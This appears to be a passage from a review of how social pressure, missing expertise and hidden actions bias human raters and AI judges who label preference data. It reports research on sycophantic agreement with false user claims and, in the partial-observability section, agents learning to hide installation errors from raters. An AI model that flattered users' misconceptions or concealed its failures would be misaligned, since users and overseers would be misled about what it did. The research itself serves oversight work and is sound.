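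Payment for correct answers has mixed effects. It reduced the error rate in Franzen and Mader's experiment from 33% to 25%. They also describe an earlier experiment by Baron and colleagues, with only 90 participants, in which payment cut conformity by about half on easy tasks but increased it on difficult ones. This may be because people who can't work out the answer see following the majority as their best chance of earning the money. A bonus for accuracy could therefore make raters follow others more closely on the questions they find hardest.

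### Visible votes

Raters can influence one another if the interface shows earlier votes. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested this on a news website where readers rate each other's comments. Over five months, the researchers randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. Random assignment was essential because a comment with a high rating may simply be a good comment.

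An artificial positive rating on a comment made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final rating by 25% on average. Artificial negative ratings had no comparable effect, because other readers corrected them. Random mistakes by the first voters would therefore not cancel out, because readers would tend to correct only those that counted against a comment.

According to the abstract of *Social Influence Bias*, some of the increase came from changed opinions and some from higher turnout on a site where readers tend to vote comments up. The changed opinions could carry over to a labelling project in which every rater must judge every assigned pair, but the turnout effect would not, so the 25% is a poor guide to the size of the problem there. Taylor points out in a short summary of the work, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), that visible ratings make the outcome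 depend on the order of events. A hundred raters who vote in sequence, each seeing the running total, can give far less information than a hundred who vote alone.

### How much agreement counted in 2023

These experiments show that pressure can change judgments, but not how much it has affected the data that developers use. An early estimate comes from Sharma and colleagues. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, they took 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic had published in 2022. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. Each comparison produced a value φ of +1, 0 or −1, and Sharma and colleagues then fitted the formula

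P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃),

where each weight α measures how much a feature helps an answer to win when the others are equal. The formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with the reward difference split into named parts.

The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although an authoritative tone sometimes mattered more. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. A 6-point change, from 50% to 56%, corresponds to a bias of about 0.24 in the log-odds, which is enough to tip the choice between two answers of nearly equal quality but much too small to outweigh a clear difference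 in quality.

However, the weight on matching beliefs doesn't measure error. GPT-4 labeled which answer better matched the preferences, biases and beliefs that the user had stated or implied. A meatless recipe for a vegetarian does well on this feature, and so does an answer that confirms a conspiracy theory. Including truthfulness in the formula solves only part of the problem, because when two answers are equally truthful, the one that suits the user better may well be the better answer.

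### Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta published *From Preference Data to Personalization*, which studies this problem directly. It begins with an audit of human labels and also examines the rubrics of AI judges and the effect of giving a chatbot the user's profile.

The audit uses a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to identify the claims in the user's prompt and give each a validity label. For example, the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space is labeled invalid, the claim that turmeric cures arthritis is labeled unsupported, and the claim that remote work is more productive is labeled contested. The other labels are valid, partially valid, value-based and unverifiable. Unverifiable claims include those about personal experience, such as an argument with one's boss. The model then rates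 each answer's agreeability from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). Failing to challenge a claim that needs correction counts as inappropriate agreement, and strongly challenging a valid claim counts as inappropriate pushback.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made at least one claim, which left 41,783 graded instances. In HH-RLHF, crowd-workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public voted between answers that usually came from two different models. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four answers, and the team split each choice into pairs.

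In the table below, the gap is the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The last two columns give the corresponding difference for inappropriate agreement and inappropriate pushback.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Inappropriate agreement | Inappropriate pushback |
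|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 | −2.5 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 | −4.1 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 | −0.7 |

Raters slightly favoured agreeable answers. When the two answers differed in agreeability, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The preference nearly disappears when only unwarranted agreement is counted. Raters also tended to reject answers that wrongly challenged the user, so part of their apparent preference for agreement is a reasonable dislike of mistaken corrections. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite similar earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that preferred answers in four datasets were only slightly more sycophantic than rejected ones.

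The gap varies by type of prompt. If raters simply liked agreement, it should be positive everywhere, including on prompts where the user is wrong. Openness here means how willing the user seems to hear disagreement, from defensive (low) to inviting criticism (high), and stakes means how much harm a wrong response could do.

| Prompts | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
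| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Valid claims, low openness | +19.3 | +21.8 | +8.6 |
| Valid claims, high openness | +13.9 | +13.4 | +3.2 |
| Invalid claims, high openness | +6.7 | −3.5 | +4.1 |
| Low stakes | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| High stakes | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

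On valid factual claims, all three groups of raters favoured agreement, as they should. They differed on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where Chatbot Arena voters strongly preferred the more validating answer, while Community Alignment annotators showed no such preference. In one of the team's moral prompts, a user whose landlord ignored black mould for six months wants to ruin the landlord's ratings by posting from several accounts. Higher stakes went with a larger gap in Chatbot Arena and a smaller one in HH-RLHF.

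In Chatbot Arena, the voter is normally the person who wrote the prompt, so a defensive prompt usually comes from a defensive rater. When voters had made an invalid claim but invited criticism, they slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

Some of these differences may be chance. The breakdown includes any group of more than 100 comparisons, and in a group near that minimum, the margin of error on a gap would usually exceed 10 points. The −2.3 could easily be noise, but the +23.4 is too large for that. The gap also varies within a dataset. Among Community Alignment annotators in the United States, it was +10.1 on invalid factual claims and −14.2 on contested claims that users made about themselves.

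These results are evidence against a fixed bonus for agreement in the log-odds model. The bias term has to depend on the prompt, as b(x, y, y′) allows, and probably also on who the raters are and what the developer asks them to do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a Chatbot Arena voter picks a personal favourite, whereas a Community Alignment annotator may think more about values. The comparison can't establish this, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers. In Chatbot Arena, for instance, the more capable of the two models may also be the more agreeable. Language doesn't explain the difference, since the gap in the English part of Community Alignment is only +0.7. A stronger test would have raters judge the same pairs under both sets of instructions.

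### Checking the AI grader

These results all depend on a language model grader's judgment of which claims are valid. Three team members judged whether each of 299 answers was inappropriate agreement, and the grader matched their majority verdict on 275, or 92%. It flagged all 131 answers that the majority had flagged, plus 24 that the majority had accepted. It also matched the verdict of five experts on 92 of 99 answers in a separate set.

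The excess flags amount to about 14% of the answers that people found acceptable. If the grader makes this mistake equally often with preferred and rejected answers, the measured gap in inappropriate agreement shrinks by about 14%, and the true gap for HH-RLHF would be about 2.7 points instead of 2.3. If the grader makes the mistake mostly with warm answers, and raters like warmth, the measured gap is too large.

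Neither test scores the validity labels separately. If the grader makes the same mistake as the user, it will label the claim valid and the agreement appropriate, which would make the raters look better than they are. Such errors are unlikely to explain the result for factual claims. If HH-RLHF raters favored agreement by 50 points on false claims and not at all on true ones, 29% of the factual claims labeled valid would have to be false to produce the observed +14.5. Labeling errors are a greater concern for moral claims, the source of the +23.4, because it is less clear what makes a moral claim invalid.

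Two other models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, regraded many of the same pairs. All three graders found a positive overall gap in every dataset, ranging from 7.1 to 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 to 10.2 in Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 to 3.4 in Community Alignment. But when judging which answer in a pair was more agreeable, or whether the two tied, any two graders gave the same verdict on only 54% to 61% of pairs. The original grader was also stricter than Gemini 3.1 Pro, flagging 42% of answers as inappropriate agreement compared with 31%.

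This kind of random disagreement pulls a measured gap towards zero, so raters may like agreement more than the totals suggest. The regrading also covered only the totals. The direction of the overall preference is therefore well supported, but the breakdown by validity, which most of the argument relies on, depends on one model's labels. People could test the breakdown by fact-checking a few hundred of the claims.

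### Raters who label their own prompts

Shapira and colleagues expect shared misconceptions to matter most when the person who wrote a prompt also labels the answers, an arrangement they call author-coupled labelling. They conjecture that it produces more sycophantic reward models and language models than labelling by independent people.

Suppose that 20% of people believe the sun is yellow in space. Believers pick the answer that agrees with them 90% of the time, and people who know better pick it 20% of the time, perhaps out of kindness. If the users who state the belief also label the answers, they pick the agreeing answer 90% of the time. Randomly chosen strangers would pick it 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 34% of the time, so a reward model trained on their labels learns to prefer the correction. But if 70% of people hold the belief, strangers pick the agreeing answer 69% of the time. Independent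 labelling therefore protects against rare misconceptions much better than against common ones.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and no direct test seems to exist. The large Chatbot Arena gap on invalid moral claims fits it, since Arena voters generally judge answers to their own prompts. The conjecture fits less well with the larger overall gap in HH-RLHF, where the instructions only asked crowd-workers to choose as if they had written the request, or with the finding that Arena voters who invited criticism did not favour agreement with their invalid claims. Sharma and colleagues' results also suggest that using independent raters is not enough to prevent errors. Their crowd-workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, but still preferred the correct answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

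A good experiment would have authors and strangers label the same pairs, then ask both groups whether they believe the claim. Strangers who believe it share the author's misconception but have no personal stake in the answer. If they choose the agreeing response as often as authors do, the shared belief explains the bias. If authors choose it more often, people also enjoy being told they are right, a normative effect that Shapira and colleagues leave out of their explanation.

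### Collecting labels under less pressure

The most obvious change is to have someone other than the user who wrote the prompt rate the answers. This suits factual questions better than matters of taste, where the user knows best whether an answer was useful. A developer could therefore keep the user's preference and have strangers judge the factual claims. Strangers can still be too lenient, so the developer should also test them on pairs with a known correct answer, both with and without the user's stated belief.

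Hiding other people's votes until a rater has answered should keep raters from following each other. Deutsch and Gerard's experiment suggests that a written record of their own answers also helps if raters see the votes later. When students wrote their answers on paper before seeing anyone else's, average errors fell from 7.1 to 1.7 face to face and from 5.9 to 1.4 behind partitions, even though they did not sign the paper and knew that nobody would collect it. Writing on a pad that they wiped clean after each trial helped less, with an average of 3.9 errors. A rating interface could work like the paper by permanently saving a rater's first answer before showing any others.

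Discussion among raters can still be useful, since a colleague may point out a fact that someone missed. The developer should then store the labels from before and after the discussion, because only the earlier ones can be used to measure independent agreement. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' own validation, three annotators first worked alone, then discussed the conflicting cases and revised their labels. Any two of them agreed on 91% to 97% of the final labels, but the team warns that these figures do not measure independent agreement. Asch's result with a single ally also suggests that a rater who has to see other opinions should see at least one dissenting opinion, if there is one.

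Bhattacharjee and colleagues also recommend balancing true and false claims in the data. Suppose 90% of the pairs concern true claims, on which raters choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and 10% concern false claims, on which they choose it 30% of the time. The raters are mostly right in both groups, but they choose the agreeing answer in 75% of all comparisons. A reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones will learn to reward agreement in general. This reward tilt comes more from the mix of prompts than from the raters. With equal numbers of true and false claims, raters would choose the agreeing answer only 55% of the time, and agreement alone would poorly predict their preferences.

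Balancing doesn't change individual labels, so it doesn't help where most raters choose the false answer. The developer also has to know which claims are false. For a large dataset, that probably means using an AI grader, with the same untested validity labels as in the audit. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on rebalanced data, so how much balancing helps is unknown.

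## Human raters who lack the expertise to judge

Hiding the user's opinion and other raters' votes removes social pressure, but it doesn't help a rater who can't tell which answer is right. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. A rater with no medical training has to choose between an incorrect "yes" written in three confident, tidy paragraphs and a correct "no" written in two clumsy sentences.

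### Guessing and judging by appearances

A rater who lacks the expertise to judge two answers will probably start with what they can check, such as whether each answer addresses the question or contradicts itself. If both answers pass, the rater could do some research, but the instructions may forbid it or the pay may not cover the time. The rater can then guess, or go by visible signs such as fluency, length, confidence and formatting. These signs are often somewhat informative, since people who know a subject tend to explain it more clearly than people who don't.

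Suppose the better-presented answer is correct in 700 of 1,000 pairs that the rater can't check. A rater who guesses labels about 500 pairs correctly, while one who always chooses the better-presented answer labels 700 correctly. A reward model trained on the guesses learns no preference in these pairs, but one trained on the more accurate labels learns to reward presentation and ranks the wrong answer higher in all 300 pairs where the plainer answer is correct.

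In the log-odds model, reliance on presentation is a bias term:

log[P / (1 − P)] = κ(x)[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)] + w[s(y) − s(y′)].

Here s(y) is how well presented an answer is, and w is how much the rater relies on presentation. For a rater who guesses, κ and w are both close to zero. Suppose the correct answer about the medicines is 2 points higher in quality but 2 points lower in presentation, and w = 0.6. A pharmacist with κ = 1 has log-odds of 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 of choosing the correct answer, and so chooses it 69% of the time. An untrained rater with κ = 0.1 has log-odds of 0.2 − 1.2 = −1 and chooses it 27% of the time. Both rely on presentation equally, but the untrained rater knows too little to outweigh its effect.

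People mention these signs when they explain why they trust an answer. Respondents in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) liked how clearly AI answers were explained, and the objective tone increased their trust. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examines Reddit posts by laypeople who had used AI for real legal problems, and concludes that they relied on the advice because it sounded lawyer-like and reassuring. But people don't always know why they trust something, so an experiment that changes the tone of an answer is better evidence.

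### Confident wording and missed factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They first examined what overall quality scores measure. One group of crowd-workers marked 900 texts for ten types of error, and another group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Most of the texts were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models.

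The team then used Lasso regression, a method that predicts the score from the errors and sets the weights of unhelpful predictors to zero:

score ≈ c − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − … − w₁₀e₁₀,

where each e records whether the text contains one type of error, and each w is the number of points that the error costs. Refusing a reasonable request cost the most. Factual errors cost much less, as did inconsistency, which means misreporting something in the user's request. Four types had no weight, but these were also the rarest, each occurring in under 1% of texts.

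The low weight on factual errors could mean that raters noticed them and didn't much mind, or that they didn't notice them. The regression can't separate these explanations well because crowd-workers also recorded the errors, and an error that nobody recorded can't explain a low score. Crowd-workers also agreed least about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) and most about refusals (0.94).

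Hosking and colleagues gave language models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously, and checked 300 examples of each error type themselves. Compared with these checks, crowd-workers underestimated factual errors and inconsistency, more so when the text was assertive and less so when it was cautious. Crowd-workers reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. A cautious tone therefore lowered perceived accuracy while actual accuracy rose, a pattern that random error would not produce.

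Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), but this is weaker evidence of bias because better answers may simply sound more assured. The researchers did the reference checks themselves and admit they were not strictly unbiased. The models date from 2023, so the size of each weight probably doesn't carry over to current models.

### The same answers before experts and lay raters

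Comparing experts with laypeople shows more directly how missing knowledge affects judgment. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3, now a very old model, answered 150 patient questions from an online health service. Four physicians rated the accuracy of each answer as yes, maybe or no. The team classed an answer as low-accuracy if most of its ratings were "maybe" or "no". Laypeople who didn't know the source then judged a selection of these answers alongside answers by doctors.

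The laypeople called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. They also found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand than the doctors'. The difference in accuracy between the two kinds of AI answer mattered to physicians but had at most a slight effect on the laypeople's judgments.

The physicians' labels may be too harsh, however. In another test, physicians who knew who wrote each answer rated AI answers well below doctors' answers, while a separate group who didn't know rated the two about equally. The physicians who sorted the AI answers into high and low accuracy also knew the source. Some of the low-accuracy answers may therefore have been better than their label, which would make the laypeople look more gullible than they were. Experts who rate answers should not be told who wrote them.

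*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a small comparison of newer models. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated the same 90 answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 to questions from a medical forum. The physicians clearly distinguished between the models and rated ChatGPT's answers the most accurate and least harmful. The laypeople rated all three models favourably, with little difference between them. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated more accurate and complete were harder for laypeople to understand. But the physicians scored medical accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople scored trustworthiness, clarity and how easy the advice was to act on, so some of the contrast may come from what each group was asked to rate rather than from expertise.

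Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, avoided this problem by giving two raters with clinical training and 94 laypeople versions of the same checklist. Both groups judged GPT-5.6's replies to people who had described personal troubles on Reddit. They looked for three behaviours: soothing the user, reframing the situation, and endorsing the user's view of what happened and who was to blame. The clinically trained raters set the reference, and about three laypeople judged each reply.

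| Behaviour | Cases marked by both trained raters that the lay majority caught | Cases marked by neither that the lay majority also left unmarked | Agreement between the trained raters (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% | 0.80 |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% | 0.69 |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% | 0.40 |

Laypeople missed 12 of the 30 clear cases of endorsement, even though endorsement was on their checklist. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

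This matters for sycophancy because a rater who doesn't notice that an answer endorses the user's view can't mark it down, even without any pressure to agree. When Chi and colleagues told the model to answer as a close friend, it endorsed more and reframed less than when they told it to answer as a therapist. Laypeople found the two styles about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. They showed no clear preference for endorsement, so here the lack of training looks more like low κ than a bias towards agreement. Endorsement isn't always a fault, since some users really have been treated unfairly.

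Expertise matters more on some tasks than on others. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that crowd-workers agreed with experts much less than two AI judges did when rating the coherence, consistency and relevance of summaries. On fluency, neither the crowd-workers nor the AI judges agreed with the experts. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), attentive non-experts labelled texts from three earlier studies and disagreed with the original experts no more than with one another, so careful raters may not need expertise on some tasks.

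### Raters who can't see what the AI did

A rater may also judge wrongly because part of what the AI did is hidden. This is increasingly common as AI agents run commands, edit files and browse the web out of the user's sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study this problem, which they call partial observability. In their model, the rater sees an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s | o) about which events s produced it. The rater then judges the observation by the average quality of those events:

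r_obs(o) = Σ_s B(s | o) r(s).

In one example, an agent can try to install some software and can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention the software, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. Suppose a working installation is worth 4, skipping it 0, a visible failure −2, and a hidden failure −4 because the user won't know to fix it. Half of all attempts succeed, and the log shows every success.

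A trusting rater who sees nothing in the log believes there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure, and so values the log at 0.25 × (−4) = −1. A suspicious rater puts the chance at 75% and values it at −3. The average values are then:

| Agent's behaviour | True value | Value to the trusting rater | Value to the suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Tries, and shows errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
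| Tries, and hides errors | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Showing errors is the best policy, but training on the trusting rater's labels favours hiding them. The preference switches to showing errors when the rater's estimate of the chance of a hidden failure reaches one half.

The resulting error is a bias, and it grows as the rater becomes more consistent. When both attempts fail, the visible failure is better by 2 points, but the trusting rater thinks the hidden failure is better by 1 point. This rater prefers the hidden failure 73% of the time when κ = 1 and 88% of the time when κ = 2, because a more consistent rater follows the mistaken belief more closely. Knowing more about software helps only if it makes the rater more suspicious of an empty log.

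Lang and colleagues describe two faults that training on such labels can produce. In deceptive inflation, the agent looks better because the rater overestimates it more. (The term doesn't imply that the agent intends to deceive.) In overjustification, the agent gives up real value so that the rater underestimates it less, for example by filling the log with detail the rater doesn't want. They prove that if the same events always produce the same observation, an agent that only looks best must show at least one of these faults compared with an agent that is best but doesn't look it. Apparent value minus true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. This difference is larger for the agent that only looks best, so it must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

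### Modelling what the rater believes

If developers knew what the rater believed, they could interpret each label using the events the rater had in mind instead of the events that took place. But even unlimited labels may not reveal how much the rater values each outcome. In the installation example, a successful attempt leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. Suppose a rater who sees a success thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent was hiding errors, and values the log at 4. Both kinds of success may be worth 4 to the rater, or success with hidden errors may be worth 40 and success with visible errors 0, since 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 0 = 4. The rater would make the same choices either way, but a developer who inferred the values 40 and 0 would train the agent to hide errors.

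Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small simulations. The correction found the best behaviour in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. It failed in the fourth, where ambiguity remained. The ordinary method failed in all four. When there is no ambiguity, a small mistake about the rater's beliefs causes only a small mistake in the inferred values.

No real person has a belief about every possible sequence of events, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs through features, such as whether a proof is correct. Each answer has true feature strengths λ, and the rater believes it has strengths ε. The answer's real value is the sum of its true strengths, each multiplied by the rater's weight for that feature. The rater's judgment is the same sum with ε in place of λ. This model also covers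 missing expertise, because a rater who has read every line of a proof may still be wrong about whether it is correct.

To recover the weight a rater gives each feature, a developer must know which features the rater cares about, their true strengths, and the strengths the rater perceives. Even that may not be enough if, for example, a rater cares about correctness and layout but takes good layout as proof of correctness. The two perceived strengths are then always equal, so the developer can infer only the sum of the two weights from the labels. With this misperception, a rater who cares only about correctness would make the same choices as one who cares only about layout.

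Adding short proofs that the rater can check would help, because correctness and layout would then vary separately in the rater's mind. In general, the ambiguity disappears when the rater's beliefs cover every possible combination of features. The developer could then apply the weights to hard proofs, but would need another way to tell whether they are correct.

Lang and Forré relax the requirement for an exact list of features. A developer can use a different set, as long as a linear formula translates it into the rater's features in a way that fits the rater's beliefs. They suggest building such a set from the internal representations of large AI models. Their work is theoretical, and the proposal still needs an experimental test.

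### Experts who disagree on principle

Hiring experts is the obvious response to most of these problems. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested this in mental health. Three psychiatrists used the same detailed scoring guide to rate 360 answers that four language models had given to invented users in distress, scoring each answer on eight aspects of safety and quality.

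The psychiatrists' reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight aspects, below the common minimum of 0.40. At most about 30% of the variation in scores came from differences between answers on which the psychiatrists agreed. The reliability of individual laypeople in Chi and colleagues' study was similar, at 0.08 to 0.29, though on a different task. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most harm, and least about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

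Some pairs of psychiatrists disagreed in a consistent direction, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each of the three psychiatrists described a coherent approach to clinical work. One put safety first, another prioritised keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised cultural context.

The study had only three psychiatrists, too few to show how common such disagreement is. It may also overstate the problem for preference labels, where a rater's general severity matters little. But different clinical priorities can change which answer wins. Suppose one psychiatrist gives 5 to an answer that urges the user to call a crisis line and 1 to an answer that asks gentle questions, while another does the reverse. Both answers average 3, so a bland answer that each psychiatrist rates 3.5 would win, which may be a fair compromise even though neither psychiatrist would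 have chosen it.

Expertise therefore reduces factual errors, but experts can still disagree about what an answer should achieve. In the log-odds model, these psychiatrists differ in r, and there may be no single true r. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) similarly argues that reasonable disagreement among its three experts makes their labels unsuitable as ground truth.

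Experts also disagree more on hard items. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, experts agreed 93% of the time on texts that AI models labelled alike, but only 60% on those the models labelled differently. A developer can still ask a pharmacist whether two medicines interact, and separately record how different clinicians would want to tell the patient. Jafari and colleagues likewise recommend training methods that preserve expert disagreement instead of averaging it.

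### Time, tools and AI assistance

Experts are scarce, so developers may instead give ordinary raters more help. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how well people check suggestions they believe come from an AI. They asked 2,784 online workers to verify greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. The researchers prepared the suggestions themselves and planted mistakes like those language models had made on the same task.

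Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. They would have caught half by guessing at random, so their lack of knowledge biased them toward answering "correct".

Trust in the AI only partly explains this. Participants who had expressed favourable views of AI a week earlier missed more errors than sceptical ones did. But on another table, where the suggestion was right and seeing why took specialist knowledge, only 21% of participants judged it correctly, and the rest rejected it. People who lack a concept can wrongly accept or wrongly reject a suggestion, depending on which figure looks right. The experiment had no group working without suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions made people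 more or less accurate overall.

A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because it was small or because participants lacked the knowledge to do better. Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other half, both right and wrong, so accuracy hardly changed. Time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy, although slower participants did better once the analysis adjusted for their attitudes and background. Participants chose their own pace, so neither result shows what a longer time limit would do.

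An AI's explanations may have the most influence on the raters least able to check them. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers reviewed cases where an AI judge had disagreed with them about a report, this time seeing the judge's reasons. They deferred to the judge significantly more often when they knew the field only broadly than when they knew the topic in depth. The judge may have been right, but if it is wrong, a rater who defers to it records its error as a human opinion.

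People can also find an adviser persuasive while doubting its reliability. Participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) rated a sometimes misleading AI adviser 5.3 out of 7 for persuasiveness, compared with 4.5 for a helpful human adviser. Yet they rated the misleading AI less reliable than a helpful AI (4.0 versus 5.4), so they had noticed something was wrong. These ratings come from an exit survey and don't show how often the advice changed participants' answers.

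Assistance is safer when it gives raters something they can check for themselves. In the installation example, raters wouldn't need to interpret an empty log if a tool showed them whether the software runs. Such checks can be expensive, and Lang and colleagues mention combining a few expensive evaluations based on full information with many cheap ones based on partial information.

A developer who tests assisted raters on items with known answers should include some errors that take understanding to spot. If Beck and colleagues had planted only swapped digits, their participants would have looked fairly reliable.

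## The same two errors in AI judges

A false claim about what other people think can change an AI judge's verdict, and the judge can miss a wrong answer to a question that it couldn't have solved itself. These errors can occur even though an AI judge has no reason to spare a user's feelings and a current model can probably answer questions about drug interactions more accurately than most crowd-workers.

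### False majorities and false experts

Researchers test AI judges for social-pressure error by asking them to compare the same answers twice. The second prompt adds a cue, such as a sentence claiming that most people prefer the worse answer. The researchers made up the claim, so it isn't evidence about which answer is better. The same model can judge both times because it has no access to the first request unless the second prompt includes it, whereas a person would remember their first verdict.

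*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested five models this way. DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model, R1-70b, write out their reasoning before they answer, while GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 do not. The models judged four sets of preference pairs and answered ten-option exam questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology. One experiment presented a wrong answer as the majority's choice, and another presented it as backed by an authority. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five models and the four datasets of each kind.

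| Task | Accuracy without and with a false majority | Accuracy without and with a false authority |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 71%, 46% | 69%, 71% |
| Factual questions | 65%, 63% | 65%, 51% |

The false majority misled the AI judges on preference pairs, and the false authority misled them on factual questions. This makes some sense, because popular opinion is relevant to questions of taste and expert opinion to questions of chemistry.

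Reasoning did not reliably protect judges from these biases. On one set of preference pairs, the false majority cut DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 73% to 37%. In mathematics, though, a false authority lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by only 3 points (94% to 91%), compared with 27 points for DeepSeek-V3 (60% to 33%). The log-odds model predicts this difference, since the same bias has less effect on a judge that can work out the answer. Newer models have since surpassed all five of these judges.

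Accuracy can stay the same even when many verdicts change. In chemistry, average accuracy was 50% with and without the false majority, but the models gave the same answer both times on only 59% of the questions. Some of the changes would have happened without the false majority, because the models' output is partly random.

### Separating bias from chance

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, remove this chance variation by sending every original prompt twice. The consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the researchers repeat the prompt unchanged. The robustness rate is the share that stay the same when they add the cue. The measure of bias is then

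excess = consistency rate − robustness rate.

Suppose a judge repeats its verdict on 90% of pairs when asked again, and on 78% when the prompt mentions a majority. The verdict changed on 22% of pairs with this cue, but ordinary inconsistency accounts for 10 of those points, so the excess is 12 points. Lukassen and colleagues count a judge as biased only if the 95% interval for the excess lies entirely above 5 points. The excess can slightly underestimate the cue's effect, because a random change sometimes undoes a change the cue caused.

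Lukassen and colleagues also attach fake citations to both better and worse answers. A judge that distrusts fake citations will avoid any answer that has one, and if only worse answers had them, this bias would make the judge look more accurate. The same bias may explain why accuracy on one preference dataset rose from 66% to 74% when Wang and colleagues added false authority to the wrong answers, though they suggest instead that the citation prompted a more careful check.

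Lukassen and colleagues compared seven ordinary AI judges with eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Most typed decision models are language models adapted for this purpose. The 2026 judges in the comparison, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, cost about 37 times as much to run, so developers may use typed decision models for very large numbers of labels.

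Each of the eight typed decision models showed bias in three to eight of the twelve tests, and they were more biased than the 2026 judges. Several sided with an answer that most people supposedly preferred. Most cues mainly changed verdicts the model had been unsure of, but emotional tone had a much larger effect. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

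### Judges that see other opinions

Developers sometimes let several models discuss a question before a judge rules on it, so the judge may read other models' opinions even when nobody planted them. Hu and Qu (2026) imitated this in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* with six open-weight models, most of them small and all now old. Each model classified content as safe or unsafe, first alone and then after reading a message in which six invented peers all gave the wrong label. In a control condition, the six peers abstained.

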